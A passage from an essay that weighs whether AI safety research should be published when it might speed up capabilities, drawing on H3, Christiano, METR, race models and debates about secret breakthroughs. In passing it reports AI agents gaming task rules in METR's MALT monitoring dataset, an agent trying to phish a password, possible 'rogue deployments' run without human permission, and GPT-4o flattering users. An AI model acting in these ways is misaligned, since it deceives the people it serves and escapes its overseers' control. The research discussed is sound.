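| Associative recall | 25% | 78% and 86% | 99.8% | 100% |

The existing models were apparently poor at recalling what followed a particular symbol and at comparing symbols in different places. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. One part records the most recent symbols, another can store a symbol for the rest of the text, and H3 multiplies signals to check whether two symbols match.

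H3 also did better than the older state space models on real language. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. A transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the better of the two older models scored 24.0. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

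Anthropic's research clearly helped Fu and colleagues, but it does not deserve all the credit. They cite a different source for the associative-recall task, which exposed similar weaknesses. Much of their paper describes a faster way to run state space models on modern chips. They needed this to train the larger models, and it had nothing to do with induction heads. They were trying to close the gap with transformers anyway, but the interpretability research gave them a clear target, and they might have taken longer to find one without it.

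H3 alarmed some people in the safety community. One LessWrong user presented it as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, and noted that Hyena, a later architecture based on H3, had also drawn on the work on induction heads. A researcher who had helped start the 2023 discussion about publishing interpretability research replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. People had credited interpretability with advances before, but the researcher knew of none that had contributed to the best models, and said that clever changes to a network's structure usually stop helping once networks get bigger.

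The same researcher did not conclude that everything was safe to publish. So few of these advances last that we can't learn much from a run of harmless cases, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

H3 has mattered more than that reply suggested. Tri Dao, one of its creators, later co-developed Mamba, a state space design that builds partly on H3. Companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, much as the H3 hybrids did. These are not the most capable models, and the frontier labs keep most details of their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether their models use something similar. Even if they do, Anthropic's paper was only one of many influences on a long line of work.

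Spillover also has to be weighed against what interpretability has done for safety. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that the papers using it for capabilities were more numerous and better. The participant knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, steering a model by adding to the signals inside it. Others named a few more examples, and one objected that most interpretability researchers were trying to understand models in general and should not have to show practical results so soon. That objection is fair, but it also means that the safety benefit was still mostly a hope in 2023, while H3 already existed.

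### What interpretability had contributed by 2025

The list of improvements had grown by August 2025, when Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to critics who said that interpretability never improved models. He cited two architectures that drew on induction heads, H3 and the later BASED. He also cited better ways of steering language models from the inside, and register tokens, extra blank inputs that give an image model somewhere to store information. In an example from 2013, two researchers used a new way of visualizing an image classifier to build a better one.

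Potts studies interpretability and wanted to show that it is useful, so he had good reason to include its best successes. Several of them came from outside safety research. Researchers at Meta helped introduce register tokens, for example, and the 2013 work predates most of today's safety field. These cases show that understanding a network can help people improve it, but we can't tell from them how much the safety community's own papers have contributed.

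He also defined interpretability very broadly. Transformers need a way to track word order, and researchers who studied the limits of the original method found better ones, which helped models read very long texts. Potts counts this research as interpretability. If any careful study of how a model behaves counts, then interpretability has obviously advanced capabilities, but so has most machine learning research.

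A review from earlier the same year was more cautious. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote that understanding the mechanisms inside models could lead to more efficient architectures and better training, but they treated this mainly as a future possibility. They also wrote that the field had produced few tools that anyone used to make the most advanced systems safer. Developers still generally trained, tested and corrected their models without relying on an understanding of what happened inside them.

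OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025 fits that description. The model began to flatter users to an extreme degree. According to Potts, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find or solve the problem. The fix improved a commercial product, as Christiano expects of much safety work, but there is no sign that it made the model more capable in the sense Hendrycks cares about.

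Published cases probably don't show everything the labs have gained from safety research. University researchers normally cite the work that inspired them, which is how we know that H3 drew on Anthropic's work. A company that used an interpretability paper to improve its training would have little reason to announce it. Some of Sharkey's co-authors on the 2025 review worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and might have known of such uses, but their employers might not have let them describe any.

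## What is gained by publishing during a race?

Governments, academics and the public can no longer rely on the labs to explain how their models work. A race can therefore make a safety paper more useful, because the labs leave more unexplained and everyone has less time to find and correct mistakes. A race also reduces the paper's marginal spillover, but that is not enough reason to publish, since a paper that does almost no harm may also help nobody.

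### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Christiano described the benefits in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a July 2023 post he wrote at the request of ARC Evals. He wanted the team to share its tests, results, and observations about what models did well and badly. He would also have shared small improvements in how to build an agent if the team could not easily describe its tests without them.

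Christiano mainly argued that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how carefully to guard a model against theft partly by estimating what a thief could do with it. Governments respond to dangerous abilities they know about. Even a careful company might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from the real world, and so trust a test result it shouldn't. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

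Christiano accepted that the same information could speed up AI development. Investors might spend more if they learned that models were better than they had thought, and researchers might fix the weaknesses that a test exposed. But AI developers work with models every day, he argued, so they learn much less from a published test than a civil servant does. Extra enthusiasm would also add little, because developers are already pushing hard and are short of computing power and trained staff. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5–10 times as large as the harms.

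Given that ratio, he could have underestimated the harm from acceleration by a factor of five, and sharing would still do at least as much good as harm. He is more likely to have overestimated the benefits, because information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Soares had raised a similar doubt in his comments on Cotra's plan.

### Trading a day now for half a day later

Part of Christiano's confidence came from the idea of an overhang. He imagined companies spending billions of dollars on larger language models but only millions on turning them into agents. Companies would leave cheap improvements to agents unmade until they invested more in agents, and then make them all in a rush. Making some of these improvements earlier would leave fewer for that rush.

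He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later on, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. Researchers would be studying systems much more like the dangerous ones, and governments would be paying more attention. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the trade is worth

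*rv* − 1

| Days returned (*r*) | Value of a later day (*v*) | Net value, in present days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |

By his central guesses, the trade breaks even, although dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner. He thought one later day might well be worth more than two earlier ones, which would make the trade a gain.

The figure of 0.5 doesn't apply to every kind of result. If everything sped up by a day, AI would arrive a day earlier, so the average offset across all kinds of progress is zero. Christiano thought the offset was probably above zero for software improvements, and well below zero for more or better chips.

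There is little evidence that faster AI progress now would mean slower progress later. Unpublished AI Impacts work on past technologies found no sign that large advances slowed later progress, though its data were weak. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that practice with agents now would also make people better at building powerful ones later. Another pointed out that the argument assumes the next jump in capabilities won't be catastrophic, since a slowdown after a catastrophe would come too late to help.

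Christiano did not want safety researchers to deliberately speed up the development of agents. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, and he thought that by 2023 faster AI progress in general was harmful, though much less so than many people feared. But he thought the world would have been safer if humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 earlier, in 2012, for $250 million, using more and worse computers, because the next steps would have been prohibitively expensive.

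### Are agents a safer kind of progress?

Christiano also worried less about speeding up the development of agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that a person can read and judge. They can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought was less likely to be deceptive.

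In the comments under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Habryka predicted that companies would instead build agents by training models end to end in complicated environments, rewarding them for completing the whole task and leaving them to work out how. He thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard to inspect or align. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance, and offered to bet that models would benefit more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools.

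Christiano and Habryka were each partly right. Models now benefit greatly from written reasoning and tools, but labs achieved much of this by rewarding models for correct answers, which is closer to what Habryka expected. Christiano's optimism about agents is therefore a weaker reason for openness than it was in 2023.

The rest of Christiano's case doesn't depend on this. Habryka still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter was much less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents was harmless, but thought the value of understanding models was enough to justify a lot of sharing. A third distinguished tests that copy what people will soon try anyway from work that goes further. If people were about to build something like ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity, trying it out under controlled conditions seemed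 clearly useful to this commenter. The commenter thought that building a better version that nobody else would have tried was probably a bad idea.

One reader thought secrecy could also leave safety researchers behind. Capabilities researchers were actively discussing their ideas, while safety researchers kept some of theirs from one another. A few people in the safety community had expected agents such as Auto-GPT, but many seemed surprised by them. The reader still favoured keeping most secrecy policies for now.

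### What ARC Evals withheld and METR now publishes

ARC Evals had a specific reason to worry about spillover. Its *Managing risks of our own work* reports that the creator of Auto-GPT, an AI agent, told the team he was inspired by a description of its tests in the GPT-4 system card. OpenAI had published the card to describe the model's safety testing. ARC Evals thought a similar agent would probably have appeared soon anyway, because other programmers had already developed LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, without seeing ARC Evals' work.

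In August 2023 the team published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. According to the announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, four agents based on GPT-4 and Claude attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest ones. One of the hardest tasks was to trick a volunteer student into revealing a Harvard password. The agent drafted an email and part of a fake website but made crucial mistakes.

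ARC Evals left the transcripts and its more detailed notes on the agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its report. Its best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk, and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so it chose to be cautious.

The missing details made the results harder to interpret. One reader was surprised that the agents had failed to count the dogs in a picture, and got reasonable results from ChatGPT with almost no help. A team member explained that some agents had come close, or even succeeded in other attempts, and that very small errors often stopped them. Readers could have seen this in the transcripts. Withholding the agents' details also gave limited protection, since a programmer soon got similar results with a home-made agent, described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent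 report on language model agents*.

The report also gave the number of agents that completed each task without identifying them. This partly addressed a fear, raised by a commenter on Christiano's post, that labs would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities.

ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023 and now publishes much of the kind of material it once withheld. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for each model by name. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The analysis code and data are public, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added the data for a larger set of tasks. Labs can now compare their scores, as the commenter feared, but governments can also see how fast particular models are improving.

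METR also publishes transcripts. It collected 10,919 for *MALT* (2025), a dataset for testing whether automated monitors can catch agents misbehaving. In 103 of these, a model tried to get around the rules of its task without anyone telling it to. Christiano had thought in 2023 that agents might become about as useful as people before serious cheating of this kind appeared. METR released 7,179 of the transcripts and withheld those for tasks that weren't already public, partly because publishing them could spoil the tasks as tests of future models.

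METR still keeps many secrets, but most of those it describes belong to others. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. When a company lends METR an unreleased model, only the researchers who test it may see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff are supposed to avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, since outsiders could then work out by elimination which models they can access. METR's own agents are public, and it eventually publishes much of its work on methods and tasks.

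ARC Evals's caution in 2023 may still have been justified, because agents were new then. By 2025 they were ordinary commercial products, so a transcript revealed much less. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony that its president gave to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, which is some sign of the benefit Christiano hoped for. But investors can read the same charts as senators, and METR's publications don't measure how much money they have attracted.

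### Newcomers, tools and academics

Christiano's argument is mostly about measuring what models can do. Researchers who develop new methods have other reasons to publish, especially if they want the safety field to grow.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has told newcomers that they worry too much about spillover. This is sensible advice for most first projects. A beginner is unlikely to find something useful that every frontier lab has missed, but does need criticism, as well as a public record to get a job. Established researchers can more easily ask trusted colleagues to read an unpublished draft, so they lose less by keeping work secret.

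A small field may also gain more from each paper than a large one. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion about interpretability, one participant argued that publishing must be good for safety's relative progress, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. If a paper saved each field ten person-years of work, it would save 0.9% of a year's labour for the 1,100 safety researchers McAleese counted, but only 0.05% for a hypothetical 20,000 capabilities researchers. This assumes that both fields save the same amount of work. If 18 times as many people in the larger field can use the paper, they may save 18 times as much work, which would remove the smaller field's advantage.

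1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought people underestimated the downsides of secrecy because they saw interpretability as a theory that one great insight would complete. 1a3orn saw it partly as a technology, which improves as people use it. Thousands of programmers have improved PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, by complaining, fixing bugs and adding features. An interpretability tool could improve in the same way, but only if its makers release it.

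1a3orn accepted that such tools would probably advance capabilities, but would rather have capabilities six months further ahead in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Gaining six months in five years means progress about 10% faster, ten times Christiano's limit for a whole field of safety researchers. The argument therefore works even for someone who rejects the claim that spillover is negligible. However, it requires developers to use the tools to make models safer, and Sharkey and colleagues found in 2025 that developers generally did not.

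Publishing can also attract academics to alignment research. The University of Melbourne academic in the same discussion thought the field could not speed up by several orders of magnitude without many more people from computer science, mathematics and physics. The academic wanted to recruit them despite expecting them to choose interesting or prestigious subjects and to drift towards work that also helped capabilities.

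Another participant distrusted prestige that came from people who work on capabilities, because they would most admire work that helped them. How serious this problem is depends on who joins safety research. A machine learning professor who switches from capabilities to interpretability probably causes less acceleration than before, even if some of the new work could also help capabilities, but a mathematician who had never worked on AI might cause more.

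### When does knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

Openness might also affect how recklessly companies race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this with a mathematical model, which they summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the model, competitors are developing a technology that will give the winner a large advantage, and each can neglect safety to improve its chances of winning. The model compares what happens when competitors know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

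The answer depends on how decisive the race is, which means how strongly a competitor's capability determines whether it wins. At zero decisiveness, everyone is equally likely to win regardless of effort. In a highly decisive race, the more capable competitor almost always wins. A standard formula for contests, used here only as an illustration, shows the difference. If two companies have capabilities *x* and *y*, and *d* stands for decisiveness, the first wins with probability

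*x*^*d* / (*x*^*d* + *y*^*d*)

Suppose the companies start level, and one can become 10% more capable by skipping safety work:

| Decisiveness (*d*) | Chance of winning after skipping safety work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 99% |

Risking an accident would raise the company's chance of winning by two percentage points at *d* = 1, but could raise it from even to almost certain at *d* = 50.

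Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters enough, no competitor cuts corners on safety and secrecy makes no difference. As luck matters less, the race is at first most dangerous when each competitor knows only its own capability, since one that wrongly believes it is behind may cut corners to catch up. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous only when luck matters very little, because competitors who know they are level then have a strong reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead.

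They tentatively concluded that openness about capabilities helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs. Their result also covers only information about how capable each competitor is, such as test scores. Publishing a new training method helps rivals advance, so the model supports METR's publishing of time horizons more than it supports publishing techniques.

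An AI race could become more decisive if the leading system began doing most of the research on its successor, because a small lead might then grow quickly. According to this model, public knowledge of capabilities could do the most harm at that point, which is also when some people most want the public to know about them.

### The argument against training AGI in secret

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies should be open about training AGI. He expected the first company to build AGI to hide it for months while using it to build even more powerful systems. He guessed that labs were already waiting about three to nine months before telling the public about a new capability.

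Under such secrecy, perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system, far more capable than people, that those in charge believed was aligned. If they did align it, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

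Kokotajlo is a clearer example of a changed mind than Christiano or Hubinger. He had once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race and help someone careless to win. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not, much as the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

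He proposed that, once AI reached a certain level, companies should publish how capable their best internal systems were and explain why they considered them safe. He did not want companies to release the models themselves, because terrorists might use them. Employees should be free to criticize their company's explanation in public, and at least 10,000 outside researchers should be given monitored access to the systems. That is about nine times the number of full-time safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025, so the plan would need many people from outside the field.

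One reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Publishing internal results could show rivals which research direction works and help them raise money, and rivals could train their own models on the outputs of any system they could access. The reader also worried that the most careful companies might have the best security. Transparency would then hurt them more than it would hurt reckless rivals, whose secrets were already leaking.

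Another reader thought that investors and people in the industry mostly knew what was happening anyway, but that everyone else could dismiss it as hype without a credible source. To this reader, the more important question was whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. The sceptical reader accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2–20% chance that public pressure would reduce that spending.

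Both readers could be right, since an internal test score might give rivals a useful hint while also giving the public its first reliable evidence of danger. Kokotajlo's case is strongest for information that helps outsiders judge a system without helping them build one, such as a company's reasons for thinking it safe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a small step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

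The companies could remove their own private information from the report, but they had no right to approve it. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It also let companies withdraw silently at any time before they approved the release of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

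## Should conceptual breakthroughs still be kept secret?

A conceptual breakthrough is a new basic idea about how intelligence or learning works, rather than a measurement, a tool or an incremental result. Christiano's guess that a whole field of safety researchers would speed up AI by less than 1% is mostly about ordinary work. So someone could accept his guess and publish nearly everything they write, but still refuse to publish a breakthrough.

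People who defend that refusal rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Between them they rely on five premises:

- Anyone who understands AI well enough to align it will also see how to make it more capable.
- A few publications have most of the effect on capabilities.
- The labs would not soon find the idea by themselves.
- If someone published the idea, the labs would notice it and use it.
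- Keeping it secret costs safety research less than it costs capabilities research.

An invented case helps to test them. A theorist outside the labs is studying why trained networks end up with the goals they have when she finds a new learning rule (a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters). Today's language models learn from trillions of words, and her rule seems to teach a network just as much from a hundredth of the text. Nobody else knows about it.

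### Do alignment and capabilities share a path?

Lucius, a contributor to the 2023 LessWrong discussion about interpretability, argued that conceptual breakthroughs should still be kept secret. He wanted researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary computer code, that performed about as well as GPT-2. He thought engineers had found today's network designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork, so the designs were probably far from the best that existing hardware and data would allow. In his view, someone who understood a model that thoroughly would probably see how to improve it a great deal.

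Lucius compared the subject to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for building bombs and another for building reactors. He also thought aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal was harder than building one, so whoever solved alignment would probably have worked out most of what it takes to build AGI along the way.

Soares reached a similar view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He still supported interpretability research, guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and thought secrecy would hinder the growth the field needed. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first lead to serious capabilities improvements, and that researchers would have to stop publishing before then. He added that anyone campaigning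 for secrecy should start with people who openly publish capabilities research, long before bothering interpretability researchers.

To follow this advice, researchers must recognize when to stop, which may be hard. Lucius expected that people would often learn what an insight could do for capabilities only years after it was published. But his own standard might serve as a warning sign, because a team that can replace part of a network with code it wrote itself, without losing performance, has learned something an engineer could probably use.

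An October 2023 LessWrong post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, shares Lucius's premise that nobody can build an aligned general intelligence without knowing how to build a general intelligence. It draws nearly the opposite lesson, that researchers who avoid anything that might help capabilities will avoid the work most likely to succeed. The two lessons are compatible, because a researcher can do the work and still keep the dangerous part secret.

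The premise does not hold for all safety research. Stephen Casper, another contributor to the 2023 discussion, pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to understand, such as compressing it or forcing it into separate modules, also make it perform worse. He thought it might be especially important to publish those methods. Even Leake, who wants people to publish almost nothing about AI, makes an exception for research on what goal an AI should have, not how to give it one. One reader doubted that this exception was safe, because theories of what an agent is could also help people build agents.

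The theorist's rule fits the premise well. Safety researchers might learn from it how few examples are enough to give a network a goal, and the labs would learn how to train a model on far less data. She can't easily publish only the safety finding, because explaining why the rule works would reveal the rule.

### A long run of harmless papers

A run of harmless papers is little reassurance if a few results cause most of the harm. If one safety result in 200 were a dangerous breakthrough, a group that published 100 results would still have a 61% chance (0.995^100) of never having published a dangerous one.

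People also disagree about whether interpretability research has already advanced capabilities. In the comments under *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an October 2024 LessWrong post, one participant thought nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The participant gave little weight to papers that introduce a new technique, since these don't show that the technique is any good. Another was willing to bet that interpretability had already made such a contribution, because of the influence of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. H3 is the kind of example they disagreed about.

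The post that opened the 2023 discussion suggested that interpretability research may have caused no clear harm only because it was too far behind the most advanced models to help anyone improve them. If so, the risk will grow as the field gets better, and the lack of clear harm so far is weak evidence that future work will be safe to publish.

Physicists have faced a similar choice. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought it made sense to withhold a physics result for a specific reason, such as its use in a nuclear bomb, but pointless to withhold physics in general because someone might somehow build a bomb with it. The participant's example was research on a material that slows neutrons, which helps keep a nuclear chain reaction going. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite would work, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists tested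 less pure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians still argue about how much this delayed them.

The participant used this distinction to argue against general caution about interpretability, but it also supports keeping particular breakthroughs secret. Another LessWrong commenter said the results they would least like to see made public included methods that drastically reduced the computing power needed for a given level of capability, and methods that made AI much better at planning and acting over long periods. The theorist's rule would be an example of the first kind, since training a model of a given size on a hundredth of the data takes about a hundredth of the computing power.

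### Would the labs find it, and would they listen?

The premises about the labs are in tension. If the labs focus on making models bigger and neglect clever ideas, they may not discover the theorist's rule for many years, but they may also ignore her paper. If they search eagerly for ideas, they will read the paper, but they would probably have found the rule soon anyway. Secrecy is most valuable for an idea that is hard to discover but easy to check. The theorist's rule could be such an idea, because it might take years to derive but a lab could test it on a small model in a few days.

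Leo Gao, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in the comments on Leake's post that even people who try find it very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot. He thought it was also hard to persuade anyone else of such an idea, because other researchers have their own plans for reaching AGI and ignore ideas that lack strong experimental evidence or the support of someone they respect. In his view, the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct.

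Another commenter supported this with the history of deep learning. Some techniques, such as batch normalization, which makes training faster and more stable, work well but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. Many brilliant ideas turned out to be useless, but newcomers hear mostly about the successes, so they overestimate how much insight contributed to progress. They also can't see how far ahead the labs are, because the labs keep so much secret. Someone too frightened to test an idea may keep overestimating it.

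This is a serious problem for anyone who withholds an untested idea, but it also shows when secrecy would start to matter. Before the theorist runs any experiments, her idea is probably wrong and nobody would pay attention to it. A lab would act on it once she had trained several models and graphed the results. The commenter would hesitate to publish a trick that had passed such tests, but thought that going out of one's way to run them was already capabilities research.

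Two developments could make the labs more interested in outside ideas. A reader of Soares's post recalled an argument, from a conversation with Habryka and others, that the labs may start using interpretability to make better guesses about how to improve their models. They have often relied on trial and error, which gets more expensive as models grow. The labs can also now use AI systems to read papers and run small experiments, which makes obscure ideas easier to check. But the same systems may discover those ideas unaided, in which case there is less to gain by hiding them.

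### Byrnes's rule

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, described his rule for withholding ideas in a comment under *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. He doesn't publish an idea that would be very important if true and that people would have to discover in the course of building AGI. If the idea is true, someone else will publish it sooner or later, and then he can talk freely about the safety research that depends on it.

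Byrnes gives his reasons in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. The endgame is the period when people are already working with algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. Suppose Byrnes knows a key ingredient of AGI, X, and a colleague could use it to work out a new idea for alignment. He would rather the colleague worked on something else until X was public, or planned for each of the forms X might take. If a lab such as DeepMind discovered X and kept it secret, its safety team could work on the alignment idea. The lab could also go more slowly, because its competitors wouldn't have X.

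It may seem pointless to hide something that will come out anyway. A simple model with invented numbers shows when it isn't. Suppose dangerous AI needs the theorist's rule as well as other things, such as better hardware and engineering, that will be ready in four years. Once a lab has everything, it needs two more years to build the system. If the labs get the rule *t* years from now, dangerous AI arrives after

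max(*t*, 4) + 2 years

If the theorist publishes the rule today, *t* is 0, dangerous AI arrives in six years, and safety researchers have all six years to study the rule. The table shows what happens if she keeps it secret and it becomes public only when a lab discovers it.

| Labs discover the rule after | Dangerous AI arrives after | Delay from secrecy | Time for safety researchers to study the rule |
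|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | none | 5 years |
| 5 years | 7 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 15 years | 17 years | 11 years | 2 years |

Suppose the labs need four more years for everything else AGI requires. Keeping the rule secret then causes no delay if a lab would find it next year anyway, but it delays AGI by 11 years if the labs would otherwise take 15 years to find it. Hiding an ordinary training trick can't have this effect, because the labs can build AGI without it. It delays them by at most the time the trick would have saved.

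The last column shows the downside of secrecy. Safety researchers get more time overall but less time with the rule, so secrecy is worthwhile only if they can do a lot of useful work without the rule. Byrnes thinks they can, and lists many open problems that people can work on now. He also argues that conceptual research takes years no matter how many people work on it. New ideas also take years to become widely accepted.

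Soares has illustrated this with a toy example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of those. The other 100 consist of four separate problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if doing so lets researchers finish all 900 person-years of shared work. Someone who finds this realistic will value the 11 years in the table very highly.

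Someone who thinks safety research depends on having the right kind of system to study will value the extra time less. A commenter who agreed with Byrnes's post still thought that alignment research would eventually have stopped making progress if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, but that the field was nowhere near that point. But if the theorist's rule leads to AI very unlike today's models, researchers who don't know the rule could spend much of the extra time studying the wrong kind of system.

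The theorist must also allow for being wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the rule works and that AGI needs it, and an even chance that the labs would notice her paper. In the 15-year case, publishing would bring dangerous AI closer by an average of 40 days (11 years × 0.02 × 0.5). That is slightly more than the 36 days that Christiano's 1% limit implies for a whole field of safety researchers over ten years. If the first chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, the average falls to about five hours. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on how often people who think they have found a breakthrough are right, and Gao's argument suggests that they seldom are.

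Byrnes decides case by case whether to publish ideas that might help advance AI capabilities, and publishes when he thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. He finds this stressful and expects never to know whether he made the right decisions, but he prefers it to a blanket policy.

### What does silence cost safety?

According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, researchers were becoming so afraid of shortening timelines that they hesitated to do anything related to AI. The post distinguishes what it calls individual withdrawal, when people who worry about AI avoid working on it or don't publish their research, from slowdowns that governments impose or companies agree on. Individual withdrawal slows down only the people who are already worried, and it keeps some safety research from the people building the most advanced systems.

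A reader of Soares's post worried that a similar kind of selection would occur if only cautious researchers withheld their work, because the fastest progress would then come from teams that share freely and assume that a more capable system will automatically be safer.

The post's writer went further in the comments, suggesting that most people worried about AI should stop thinking about timelines and just ask how to make AI less risky. The writer thought fear made these people too sceptical of uncertain benefits and too quick to believe in uncertain harms. That may be true of some researchers, though Hendrycks had warned of the opposite bias in people who want to publish. Byrnes accepted many of the costs but rejected the advice, because some actions shorten timelines a lot while doing little for safety, and nobody can identify them without considering timelines. The post also doesn't estimate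 how much all this caution slows AI down, so it doesn't establish that the costs are larger than the benefits.

It does give a good example of how secrecy can spread to things that aren't breakthroughs. It quotes someone with inside knowledge of MIRI's policy, who said MIRI had worried about spreading the mindset of its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, which was supposedly useful for both alignment and capabilities. If MIRI discussed its work with other alignment researchers, they might pick up the mindset and pass it on to OpenAI. The person later thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. A mindset is much vaguer than a learning rule, and a secrecy policy broad enough to cover it would cover most conversations between researchers.

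Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compared the benefit and harm of a general ban on publishing in a comment on Leake's post. He thought more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally talented, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it full-time. That effect is much smaller than the loss to safety research if a ban slowed it by half. Diminishing returns, which Christiano stressed, make the comparison even less favourable to a ban.

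Someone replied that RLHF had helped capabilities far more than the number of people working on it would suggest. Greenblatt doubted that example but accepted that safety researchers could speed up AI substantially if their discoveries were much more useful to companies than capabilities researchers' discoveries. Defenders of secrecy about breakthroughs have that exception in mind. If safety researchers held back one result in 200, they could still share nearly everything, but the result they withheld might be the most important.

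Leake offered another reason to think secrecy would hurt safety research less than capabilities research. If alignment researchers tend to reason better, they are more likely to have the ideas they need already, so publication helps capabilities researchers more. A commenter thought alignment researchers probably needed outside ideas more. Someone who changes how a model trains can check whether its errors fall, but someone with a theory about how models become deceptive often has no such test and depends on colleagues to point out mistakes.

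That reply applies to the theorist. She can check by herself whether her rule learns from less data, but she needs critics to help her check whether it explains how networks acquire goals. Keeping everything secret could therefore harm the safety side of her work more than the capabilities side. She would do better to tell a few people she trusts than to tell nobody.

### Leake's request to publish nothing

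In May 2024, Leake asked people to keep almost all ideas and research about AI, including those that weren't breakthroughs, among trusted alignment researchers. Leake said there was no good system for sharing them privately, so people should keep them to themselves for the time being. Anyone who found that too difficult, Leake suggested, could stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as playing a video game.

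Leake argued that a publication is bad if it helps capabilities more than alignment, however small the effect. Leake also thought it unsafe to repeat ideas that are already public, because most people aren't yet paying attention to the ideas that would help them most. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't help, on this view, because readers then learn that it is powerful.

This avoids the mistake of treating a small harm as no harm. But it supports near-total silence only if almost all published safety research helps capabilities more than alignment. The commenter who argued that alignment researchers need outside critics saw this as the main disagreement. If "alignment" research did nothing for alignment, they would want people to stop doing it, not just stop publishing it. They knew of very few capabilities insights from alignment work, and suggested that Leake could describe any dangerous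 examples to a trusted third party, who could confirm them without revealing the details.

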